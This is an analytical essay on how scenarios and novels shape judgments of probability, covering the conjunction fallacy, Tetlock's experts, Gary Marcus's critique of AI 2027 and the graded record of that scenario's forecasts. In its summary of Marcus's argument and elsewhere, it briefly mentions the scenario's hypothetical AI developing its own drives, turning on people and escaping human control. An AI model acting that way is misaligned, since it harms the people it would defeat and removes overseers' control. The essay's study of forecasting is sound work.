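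The wording of the question also affects how often people make this error. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that several such biases, including this one, can be "made to disappear" if the question asks for frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found a large effect of this kind. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In response, 65% made the error of giving the second group the higher figure. When the question was instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate was 25%, and it fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55.

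That is encouraging, but a story doesn't normally prompt its readers to do any of this. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, so the high error rates don't measure how often officials make it.

### Tetlock's experts and the 158% total

One apparent remedy is to write several scenarios instead of one. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' political predictions, tried this with the experts he studied and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The economist Bryan Caplan summarized the results in "Mind Wide Open," a post first published on Econlib in 2006 and now on Bet On It.

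Scenario consultants tell clients that imagining a wide range of futures will make them less overconfident. Tetlock had his experts imagine many ways Canada might break up, and many futures for the Japanese economy. Beforehand, each expert's probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Afterward, their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average.

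Dividing each estimate by 1.58 corrects such a set, so that a 40% chance becomes about 25%. But an expert who has just imagined Quebec seceding, the Maritime provinces trying to stay with Ontario and Alberta exploring ties with the United States may not notice the error. Tetlock attributed this to the vivid images and plausible plots, which make it tiring to keep all the other possibilities in mind.

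The exercise also made the experts less accurate, since they raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. The totals are stronger evidence, because a total of 158% is wrong whatever happens to Canada, while an event that didn't happen may still have deserved a higher probability.

The experts who did worst were open-minded specialists in the subject. Tetlock calls open-minded forecasters "foxes" and those who reason from one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes usually predict better, but here the hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the odd possibilities. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found that experts strongly committed to a theory were also more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly gone another way. An open-minded AI specialist on a legislator's staff may therefore be easier to sway with a set of scenarios than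 a colleague who thinks the subject is silly.

Planning sets such as *Advanced AI*, which has five scenarios and ten endings, are a good defense against fixing on one future. But an official who gives each of the ten endings a 20% chance has made the mistake Tetlock described, because the probabilities add up to 200%. The simplest safeguard is to write down a probability for every outcome, including "none of these", and check that they total 100%.

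Training probably helps a little. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. But the course covered several biases at once, and the study measured its effect on geopolitical forecasts, not on people's judgments after reading a thriller.

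### Marcus's objection to *AI 2027*

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, applied this research to *AI 2027* soon after it appeared. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, compares its readers to people answering the Linda question. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The scenario is conceivable. There is a very small chance that events will follow it exactly, and a vastly larger chance that they won't.
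2. Its events depend on one another. The story needs AI agents that are "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, and if they come late, everything after them comes late too.
3. Many of the steps are longshots, and the story doesn't explain how engineers achieve them. One AI system keeps learning without ever finishing its training, and its successor thinks in an internal code instead of text. Researchers have worked on such problems for years, and AI has a long record of missed dates, such as the driverless cars promised for 2017.
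4. Superhuman coding would not be enough. The AI must also develop drives of its own, turn on people and defeat them, while politicians make particular choices.
5. If there are eight such steps, each with a 5% chance and independent of the others, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.
6. The authors neither estimate the chance of each step nor seriously analyze alternatives, so the storytelling does the work that forecasting should have done.

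Marcus concluded that *AI 2027* is a work of fiction. After the authors revised their dates, he repeated in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the story had always been very unlikely.

The first two premises are right, and the first follows from the conjunction rule. Marcus calls the 5% figure generous but doesn't defend it step by step, even though the result depends almost entirely on it.

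| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000000004% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |

The steps aren't independent either, and Marcus acknowledges that he assumes independence "for simplicity". A company whose AI can already do most of its coding is more likely to reach the next milestone than a company starting from nothing. For the coding steps, 5% now looks much too low, since METR's time horizon has been doubling faster than the scenario assumed. The faster doubling is much weaker evidence about whether an AI would turn on people, or whether it would win.

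The sixth premise is too strong. The timelines model puts probabilities on one step, the superhuman coder. Marcus calls that supplement thoughtful and points out that only one of its three forecasts gives superhuman coding even a 50% chance by 2027. He also acknowledges the second ending in a footnote. But he is right that the authors didn't multiply out the probabilities of the remaining steps, and a reader can't tell whether they would give the whole story a 10% chance or one in a million.

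His calculation also gives the chance that all eight steps happen as written and on time, which is a narrower event than the one governments worry about. If one step comes two years late, the story is wrong, but its ending could still happen.

### One path among many

Kokotajlo and colleagues had accepted much of this before Marcus wrote. In the scenario's introduction, they describe the story as "one of many possible futures" and compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027. They presented the whole sequence as their best guess and never claimed that it was probable.

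A best guess can be very unlikely. If a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, because heads is the better guess at every toss, but the chance of that sequence is only 0.6%. A story built from the most likely next event at each point can be very unlikely for the same reason.

Another reply to Marcus is that the main claim, that companies could lose control of a very capable AI within a few years, can be true even if the details are wrong. This is the claim that matters to a government, and loss of control could happen in many ways, whether or not the memo goes to the New York Times. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios tend to favor an outcome reached by a series of likely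 steps over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. Someone who has just read *AI 2027* could therefore overestimate the chance of that particular story and underestimate the chance of losing control in some way.

This reply is limited because the ten routes and their 5% chances are as invented as Marcus's eight steps, and a forecaster would have to list the routes and defend the numbers. Some details also matter more than others. The argument would hold without the memo, but if AI speeds up AI research only slightly, the rough dates would be wrong too.

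Details can be useful even when they are probably wrong. Tversky and Kahneman observe that a forecast of 6–9% inflation may be more useful than a forecast of 3–12%, though the wider one is more likely to come true. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that writing out the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and that concrete claims let people judge years later who was right. They also planned to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Scott Alexander hoped for a story concrete enough that people would say "that's totally wrong" and write their own. Lunt, who quotes this remark in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, thought the scenario was way off and wrote an alternative.

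### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's most practical argument for detail concerns policy proposals. On its blog, it challenges anyone with a plan for making advanced AI go well to put the plan through "scenario scrutiny", which means writing a concrete story of how it would play out. If someone proposes that the leading AI companies pause for six months, the writer has to settle details that a one-page proposal can leave out, such as which official orders the pause, who inspects the data centers and what a rival country does in the fourth month.

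One check is whether the plan works only if a major actor behaves against its own incentives. A reader objected that tariffs and incoherent export controls under President Trump show that governments don't reliably follow their incentives. The AI Futures Project replied that a plan that needs irrational behavior may still be viable, but its author should explain why to expect that behavior. Another reader thought the method leaves out the question of who has the authority to pause, verify or enforce anything. If nobody does, a story in which the pause simply happens hides the problem. This objection seems right, and the question is easy to add to the checks.

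The conjunction rule supports using scenarios to find flaws in a plan. A plan can't be more likely to work as written than its least likely step, so one hopeless step is enough to reject it. Scenarios are much worse at showing that a plan will succeed, because people overestimate how likely a smooth, detailed story of success is.

Failing to write a believable story about an outcome is weaker evidence against it than finding a specific step that wouldn't work. The team that couldn't write a believable long pause into *AI 2027* later built *AI 2040* around a much longer delay. Either the team failed the first time partly because it lacked imagination, or the second story is too hopeful, and scrutinizing the scenarios alone can't settle which.

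### Which form misleads more

None of these experiments compared a novel with a dated scenario. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters read a sentence or two, and Tetlock's experts did an analytical exercise in their own field, so applying either result to someone who has spent an evening reading *Ghost Fleet* or *AI 2027* takes some guesswork. A direct test would give one group of officials a novel, another a forecast-style scenario with the same plot, and a third nothing, then ask all three groups how likely the main event is.

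A novelist doesn't ask for a probability, so readers can enjoy the invasion of Hawaii without judging how likely it is, but the novel may still affect their later estimates. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind, and a good thriller makes a war come easily to mind. An admiral asked about the risk of war a month later may give a higher number without realizing that the novel is part of the reason, and the book contains no estimate he could use to correct it.

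A forecast-style scenario is presented as a guide to what will happen, and it includes a year that readers can mistake for a firm prediction. In the discussion under the scenario-scrutiny post, one reader said Kokotajlo had told everyone there was "a year left. Well, maybe two". Kokotajlo called this uncharitable, since his team had said all along that it didn't know when AGI would come. The reader answered that many others had also taken 2027 as a confident claim. This is only one exchange, but in November 2025 his team added a note to the scenario's front page, "to prevent misunderstandings", about the gap between their most likely year and their median estimates.

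A dated scenario is probably more likely than a novel to give an official a wrong date, because the novel offers no date to believe. The scenario is also easier to fix, because its writers can print the chance of each main step and of the whole path next to the story, and describe the path as, say, 2 futures out of 100. Tversky and Kahneman's health survey suggests that stating the chance as a count like this would prevent many of the errors.

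## How each form can be checked as dates pass

Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to make *AI 2027* "as concrete and quantitative as possible", which lets readers compare the story with events. The team graded its own chapters on 2025 and published the results in February 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

### The February 2026 grading

The grade is the pace of progress, meaning the speed of real AI progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long. For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion in October, after about six months, so on this measure alone the pace was roughly a third.

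| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Behind |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Behind |
| AI's speedup of research | Rising through 2025 | About the level assumed for early 2025 | Behind |
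| Computing power | Rapid growth | Rapid growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real problems in Python software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The forecast clearly missed, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points instead of 13.

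The research speedup forecast scored badly mostly because the authors' starting estimate was too high. After they published, METR released a randomized trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. The authors then lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of the year was close to their old one for the beginning. Measured against the scenario, AI therefore seemed to have made no progress, even though it had become more useful over the year. One of the authors told a reader that this grade was "arguably" too harsh.

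Progress on METR's time horizon was graded in two ways. It was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the timelines model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, and 0.66 times as fast as on the faulty curve that Lifland had drawn for the website. The first comparison is the right test of the model, but the second is the right test of what the authors had told the public, because most readers had seen only the faulty curve.

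The authors grouped their 15 numerical predictions by subject and averaged across the groups to get a single figure. The result was 58% to 66%, depending on the method, and they settled on roughly 65%. Without grouping, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. They preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do with it.

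The weighting matters a lot. If the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged only about 53% to produce a mean of 75%. The authors' reason for the lower figure is sound, and nobody can accuse them of choosing it to flatter the scenario. But it did suit their newer forecasts, which had moved later during 2025. They could have avoided doubts about their choice by publishing the weights with the scenario.

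### From a pace to new dates

A scenario's dates can be adjusted for the actual pace of progress by dividing the months from publication to each event by that pace. In *AI 2027*, AI fully automates coding around January 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence by about December, 32 months after publication. At 65% of the depicted speed, automating coding would take 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, until late 2027, and superintelligence would take 32 ÷ 0.65 = 49 months, until mid-2029.

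| Pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the story | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84%, median of single predictions | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 75%, mean of single predictions | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65%, the authors' choice | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 58%, lowest group average | April 2028 | November 2029 |

The choice of average therefore moves the predicted date of superintelligence by almost a year and a half. The authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. When they allowed for this in a newer model, the range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

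Dividing by the pace assumes that AI will stay behind schedule by the same proportion, which is odd for this scenario. Its main claim is that AI will speed up AI research, so progress could be slow for a while and then catch up quickly, or the speedup might never come. Nine months of data from 2025 aren't enough to determine which will happen. The ratio did change, and by November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's contribution to the speed of progress five months ahead of the scenario.

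Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had published another grading in between, in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated the pace at 70% to 90% and used 75% for their calculations, which gave mid-2027 for the automation of coding. They had dropped the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the miss on SWE-bench no longer counted. The rise from 65% to 75% should therefore not be read as a measured acceleration.

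Old benchmarks become less reliable as tests, which is a decent reason to drop them. According to a comment under the February post, OpenAI no longer considers SWE-bench Verified a good test of leading models, because some of its tests are flawed and models have seen some of the answers in training. But a forecaster who drops measures should also keep publishing the score on the original set, so that readers can see how much of any change in the score comes from dropping them.

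### Self-grading, vague claims and easy ones

The AI 2027 team also checked its own 2025 chapters almost sentence by sentence and judged most of the claims without numbers to be on pace. One success was the prediction that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could order food, but that few people would use them. OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and the product struggled to find users. The team also recorded a clear miss: AI 2027 put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap seemed to be two months at most. Harms had objected that the predicted lead was too large.

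Several other claims were hard to get wrong. In the chapter on late 2025, companies write a document describing how a model should behave and then train the model to follow it. Real companies were already doing this when the scenario appeared, and the authors admitted that "as predictions go, this was an easy one". Counting correct sentences would give this claim as much credit as a good guess about revenue.

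Vague wording causes more trouble, because the author and the reader can grade the same sentence differently. In the scenario, companies "frequently" update their models by late 2025 instead of finishing them. The authors counted this as correct, since several OpenAI releases were probably continuations of one base model. A reader who had imagined daily or weekly retraining gave it a B or B minus. Kokotajlo replied that constant retraining comes in the chapter on early 2027. That is a fair answer, but the authors could have attached a number to "frequently".

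Another reader found a bigger problem. Much of the late 2025 chapter describes an AI called Agent-1, which on the authors' own graph needs an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of human work. No AI was close to that, so the reader asked how the claims about Agent-1 could be mostly correct. Perhaps real models had many of the listed traits, such as skill at hacking, without being as capable as Agent-1. But then the grade leaves out the capability that was supposed to make Agent-1 important.

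On biological weapons, the authors wrote that AI seemed to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved to stricter safety levels. A reader pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out needing the stricter level. A company may take precautions before it knows whether a model is dangerous, so its safety level is a poor measure of what the model can do.

The August grading has an even clearer example. In the scenario, China's best models in mid-2026 are about six months behind the best American ones. The AI Futures Project judged this "basically right", citing a measured gap of about seven months. A copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on a discussion forum gives the measured gap as about four months, with the same verdict. If both figures are close enough to six months, the group should say what figure would not be. It was stricter about the rest of that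 chapter, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects. The group had seen no sign of this and counted it as a miss.

The worst result in August was for public attention to AI, which the authors had measured with a survey that showed no increase. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since people seemed to be talking about AI much more than a year before. In the forum discussion, one of them suggested that they perhaps should have left the category out, because AI doesn't improve faster when the public notices it. That is correct, and the category is irrelevant to estimating when superintelligence will arrive. But the author suggested this after the bad result, and removing the category would have raised the pace. A commenter replied that he trusted the survey more than the authors' impressions, because they mostly hear from people who are interested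 in AI. The author agreed that anyone with no other information should do the same.

An outsider can sometimes make a vague forecast checkable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines "powerful AI" precisely enough that events could refute Anthropic's prediction. By that definition, the writer puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. The writer also wishes Anthropic had made predictions for the time before powerful AI arrives. *AI 2027* makes many such predictions, which is its main advantage over a forecast that gives only a date.

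Even numerical predictions can be ambiguous. In the February post, the AI Futures Project listed figures to watch for at the end of 2026, including $55 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company. The post gave two figures for the time horizon. A typical run of the original model reaches about three working weeks, while a run of the newer model, adjusted to the scenario's speed, reaches about a year. A reader asked which one was the prediction. A real horizon of three months would be far ahead of the first figure but far behind the second.

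### Outside graders and a baseline

Someone in Hamburg with no connection to the authors keeps an online tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. AI agents gather evidence every week, and the owner approves each change to a prediction's grade. About a year after publication, the tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable.

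The tracker's owner adds up the first three groups and reports that 27 of the 53, or 51%, are doing well. The share rises to 61% without the nine that nobody can test yet, and to 87% without the 13 "emerging" ones as well. All three figures are correct, so a reader should check what the total includes before quoting any of them. The tracker is not fully independent, because the owner uses the authors' own gradings to calibrate some of the scores.

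It found that predictions about security and government tended to come true early, while those about benchmarks came true late. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, showed its skill at hacking about a year before the scenario's AI does. The 65% pace would therefore have been a poor reason for an official to worry less about hacking.

Graders have also checked *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. The essay is an argument rather than a story, but it includes dated predictions, and it calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". One scorecard made two years later rates three of the eight predictions it covers as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

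Two graders disagreed about Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. One chose AI revenue, which he had expected to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, because the highest estimate that March was $60 billion. A reader objected that this was within a factor of two with several months left, and the grader changed the wording. The other chose his prediction that open-source models would fade, because free Chinese models were only three to six months behind the best. That verdict depends on what "fade" means, since the best models are still proprietary. It is good practice to add a sentence explaining which meaning a verdict uses and what would reverse it, as the second grader did. The grader said that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse this one.

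A score also needs a baseline, because getting something right shows no special skill if everyone who followed AI expected it. Epoch AI, a research group, provides one in its analysis of a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
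| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench, so readers can infer little about *AI 2027* in particular from its error there. They greatly underestimated revenue, while *AI 2027* came close. The comparison is rough because the scenario's figure is for one company and the survey's is for three. The survey also gave forecasters an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that if they had started from the correct figure, $6.4 billion, and applied the fastest growth rate that many of them assumed, they would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

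The AI Futures Project helped write the survey analysis. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the survey can show whether *AI 2027* did better than people who already shared much of its outlook. Economists or civil servants might have been a more useful baseline for a government.

Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If their confidence was justified, about 80% of those ranges should contain the true value. For RE-Bench 87% did, so the respondents were a little too cautious. For revenue only 58% did, so they were badly overconfident. This test doesn't work for single-valued predictions, like most of those in the story of *AI 2027*.

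The survey also limits what anyone can conclude from a 65% pace. Respondents who expected the all-capable machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later, with no statistically significant difference. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, so a year of good benchmark forecasts would not settle their disagreement. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades.

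### Failed dates and failed mechanisms

Kokotajlo's earlier dated story, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), described each year from 2022 to 2026 and came out more than a year before ChatGPT. He argued that most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, so he worked forward from the present, guessing one year at a time. Scott Alexander later wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but also listed several things he got wrong.

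*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) gives a more careful count for the first three years. It picks out 35 claims and scores each one for correctness and difficulty.

| Year described | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

That makes 19 claims right, 9 in between and 7 wrong. The difficulty scale runs from 1, for something people generally knew already, to 5, for a claim with no trend behind it. An easy prediction such as "the hype is building" can therefore count as correct but earn little credit. All the wrong claims were rated 3 or higher. The grader spent only about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition and changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, so the totals are approximate.

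The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. This decline is normal for a story in which each year builds on the last. Readers should therefore be careful with the February 2026 grade, which covers the first nine months of *AI 2027*, when its predictions had the least opportunity to go wrong.

The 2021 essay's record is also subject to a selection effect, because people still discuss the essay due to how much of it came true, while few people check the forgotten blog posts from that year that got AI wrong. Kokotajlo's record is impressive, but it is only one record, and we noticed it afterward. *AI 2027* is a better test of his method because a large audience was following it from the day it was published.

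In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about the essay. Kokotajlo's answers show two ways a forecast can fail. The event can come earlier or later than predicted, or the mechanism can be wrong, either because the event happens for another reason or because the supposed cause is present and the event doesn't follow.

Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would limit chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. He correctly predicted that AI agents would browse the web and use computers by 2025, but he was wrong about how companies would train them. He expected companies to train language models to play games such as Diplomacy, and they used mathematics, coding and web research problems instead. Scoring only the events and their dates would give him full marks for the agent forecast and fewer for the chip forecast, although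 the chip forecast probably showed a better understanding of the world.

Kokotajlo's forecast about propaganda seems to have failed in both ways. He expected AI to fill politics with persuasion by the middle of the decade and Americans to split into separate internets along ideological lines. Some people did move to new platforms, but Collier objected that AI was not the reason. Kokotajlo agreed that he was probably wrong, then added that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realizing it. He may be right, but his claim is no longer falsifiable if it fits both propaganda that people notice and propaganda that they don't.

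He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but they ran late and the shortage got worse. He accepts that he was too optimistic, but says his predictions didn't include enough numbers to judge how wrong he was. *AI 2027* has many more numbers, so he seems to have learned from this.

For a government, a wrong mechanism is usually a more serious error than a wrong date. If AI speeds up AI research two years later than *AI 2027* says, the measures that made sense against a fast takeoff still make sense, and officials have more time to prepare them. But if AI never speeds up research very much, the case for those measures is far weaker, even if every revenue figure was right. The research speedup is therefore the scenario's most important mechanism, and also one of the hardest things in it to measure. The evidence available in February 2026 ranged from METR's trial, in which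 AI slowed people down, to a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported coding twice as fast.

### What checking a novel could mean

Readers can also see when a dated novel turns out to be wrong. General Sir John Hackett, who had commanded NATO's Northern Army Group, published *The Third World War: August 1985* in 1978 with the help of other senior officers and advisers. It reads like a history written after the war. The Soviet Union and its allies invade West Germany, and NATO holds because its members spent the preceding few years strengthening their forces. A Soviet missile destroys Birmingham, the West destroys Minsk in return, and the Soviet Union falls apart.

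As a forecast, Hackett's *The Third World War: August 1985* failed, because that month passed without a war. The Soviet Union did collapse, as it does in the book, but six years later and without a war in Europe or a nuclear strike. The collapse should not count as a late success, because the book got the date and the mechanism wrong and only the outcome right.

Hackett meant the book as a warning that NATO needed stronger conventional forces, which makes its failed prediction harder to judge. NATO countries did spend more in the early 1980s, so his supporters can say that rearmament prevented the war, but they could also have said he was right about the danger if war had come. The year in the title is the easiest part to check, but checking it does little to test his argument that a weakly armed NATO would lose if the Soviet Union attacked. That argument was never tested because the Soviet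 Union didn't attack. Readers could still check earlier steps, such as whether NATO bought the weapons in the book and whether they performed as described.

*AI 2027* has some of the same problem. If governments force companies to slow down and superintelligence doesn't arrive, its authors can say that people listened. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues made this explicit for their later forecasts, which now apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is a reasonable way to separate technology from politics, but almost any regulation could then excuse a missed date unless the forecasters say beforehand how large a slowdown must be to count.

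Most novelists avoid the difficulty by being less exact. Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* (1986), about another Soviet attack on NATO, doesn't say what year the war happens, so no year could prove it wrong. *Ghost Fleet* is similarly inexact. Its blurb says that every trend and technology in it "is real, or could be soon", which sets no date by which an unbuilt weapon would prove the claim wrong.

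Ten years after the novel came out, Singer and Cole (2025) reviewed its predictions in *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, an interview for the website War on the Rocks. Asked which predictions had proved most prescient and which had not developed as they expected, they answered the first part with a list of what they call "Ghost Fleet moments": closer military ties between China and Russia, a Navy railgun program that ended too early, and an eccentric, space-obsessed billionaire involving himself in national security.

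They named no failed prediction for the second half, but said they had lacked room to write more about information warfare and political division and would include much more of both today. Admitting an omission like this is easier than admitting an error, because it implies that what they did include was right.

Their list has some good entries. When they began writing in 2012, many American officials still hoped to make China a partner, so great-power rivalry was far from an easy prediction. The billionaire is also a striking match, but that is weak evidence because nobody knows how many characters and gadgets they could have chosen from. The railgun is hardly a prediction, because whether the Navy gave it up "too early" depends on whether it will need one, and only a war could show that.

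Singer and Cole also cite Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns against American networks, as signs that the United States is still vulnerable. These are better evidence than the billionaire because the novel's war starts with a cyberattack that cripples American forces. But they support only part of that scenario, because the real hackers got in through networks, while the novel's attack relies on sabotaged chips.

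To check the novel fairly, a grader would list its technologies before looking at the results, and the endnotes would be a good place to start. For every technology in the notes, the grader would write down what it does in the novel and then find out whether any military had it in service by 2025. The grader would count failures as well as successes and give less credit for weapons that were already close to working in 2015. This would take a few weeks and would show how well Singer and Cole judge military technology, but not whether they were right about the war.

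## What being judged wrong costs each form

Critics pronounced *AI 2027* wrong in November 2025, about 25 months before the end of 2027. They were reacting to a post by Kokotajlo rather than to a missed event. He had written that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own forecast was now "around 2030", and they took the revision as an admission of defeat.

Novelists don't face this risk. Nobody expects Singer and Cole to announce every few months whether they still think China might invade Hawaii, so they can change their minds in private.

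### How Kokotajlo's forecast moved

Kokotajlo's forecast had been changing for years before he published. The AI Futures Project compiled a history of his median date for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When he gave the forecast | Median for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
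| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 |
| February to April 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |

The two oldest figures are reconstructions. In 2018, for example, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and his colleagues converted that into a median of roughly 2070. The November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return", not for AGI.

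By far the largest changes came between 2018 and 2020. His median reached 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI and remained at 2027 for two years. Lifland and Jurkovic's work on the gaps between benchmarks and real jobs then helped persuade him to move it to 2028. Between publication and January 2026 it moved by another two and a half years, a big change for an event he had put about three years away.

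Marcus announced in November that the scenario had "officially been postponed" and that even Kokotajlo now agreed AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's median was about 2030, so this only slightly exaggerates his view. But Marcus also wrote that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and Kokotajlo's revision doesn't support that. Lifland told Filan that early in 2026 Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

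According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, then a senior policy adviser at the White House, was furious and felt that someone had sold him "a bill of goods". The phrase is Marcus's, and Marcus had attacked the scenario from the start, so it is weak evidence of exactly what Krishnan objected to. But it suggests that at least one official had taken the year as almost a promise.

Krishnan announced in June 2026, without giving a reason, that he would leave at the end of the month, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). The authors' forecasts did not return to 2027 until November. When officials change jobs, their successors may have heard that the scenario failed but nothing about what happened later.

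### The January headlines

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model. The Guardian reported in January that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. According to the article, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and had set 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. Coverage in the business magazine Inc. was less accurate. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opens with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, but in the scenario almost everyone dies in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

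The AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors in the coverage. Some reporters had implied that the team was confident about 2027. Several had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's output at median settings. They had also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although the website defaulted to the settings of Lifland, who expects everything later. Comparing the same measure for the same person gives much smaller delays.

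| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports, for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

Reporters deserve most of the blame for the claim about April 2027, but not for the rest. The team admits it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, which made the comparison "tricky". A reporter who wanted one old date and one new date would naturally take the year from the title and the year on the website. The Guardian did mention that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, but it still announced a delay in its headline. The team has since changed the default settings to Kokotajlo's.

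In October 2026, nine months after the correction, Voss (2026) still reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Neither year was his median at the time in question, and by October he had moved his forecast earlier again.

### The forecasts shorten again

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the dates about a year and a half earlier. It mostly concerned a milestone called the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved earlier by a similar amount.

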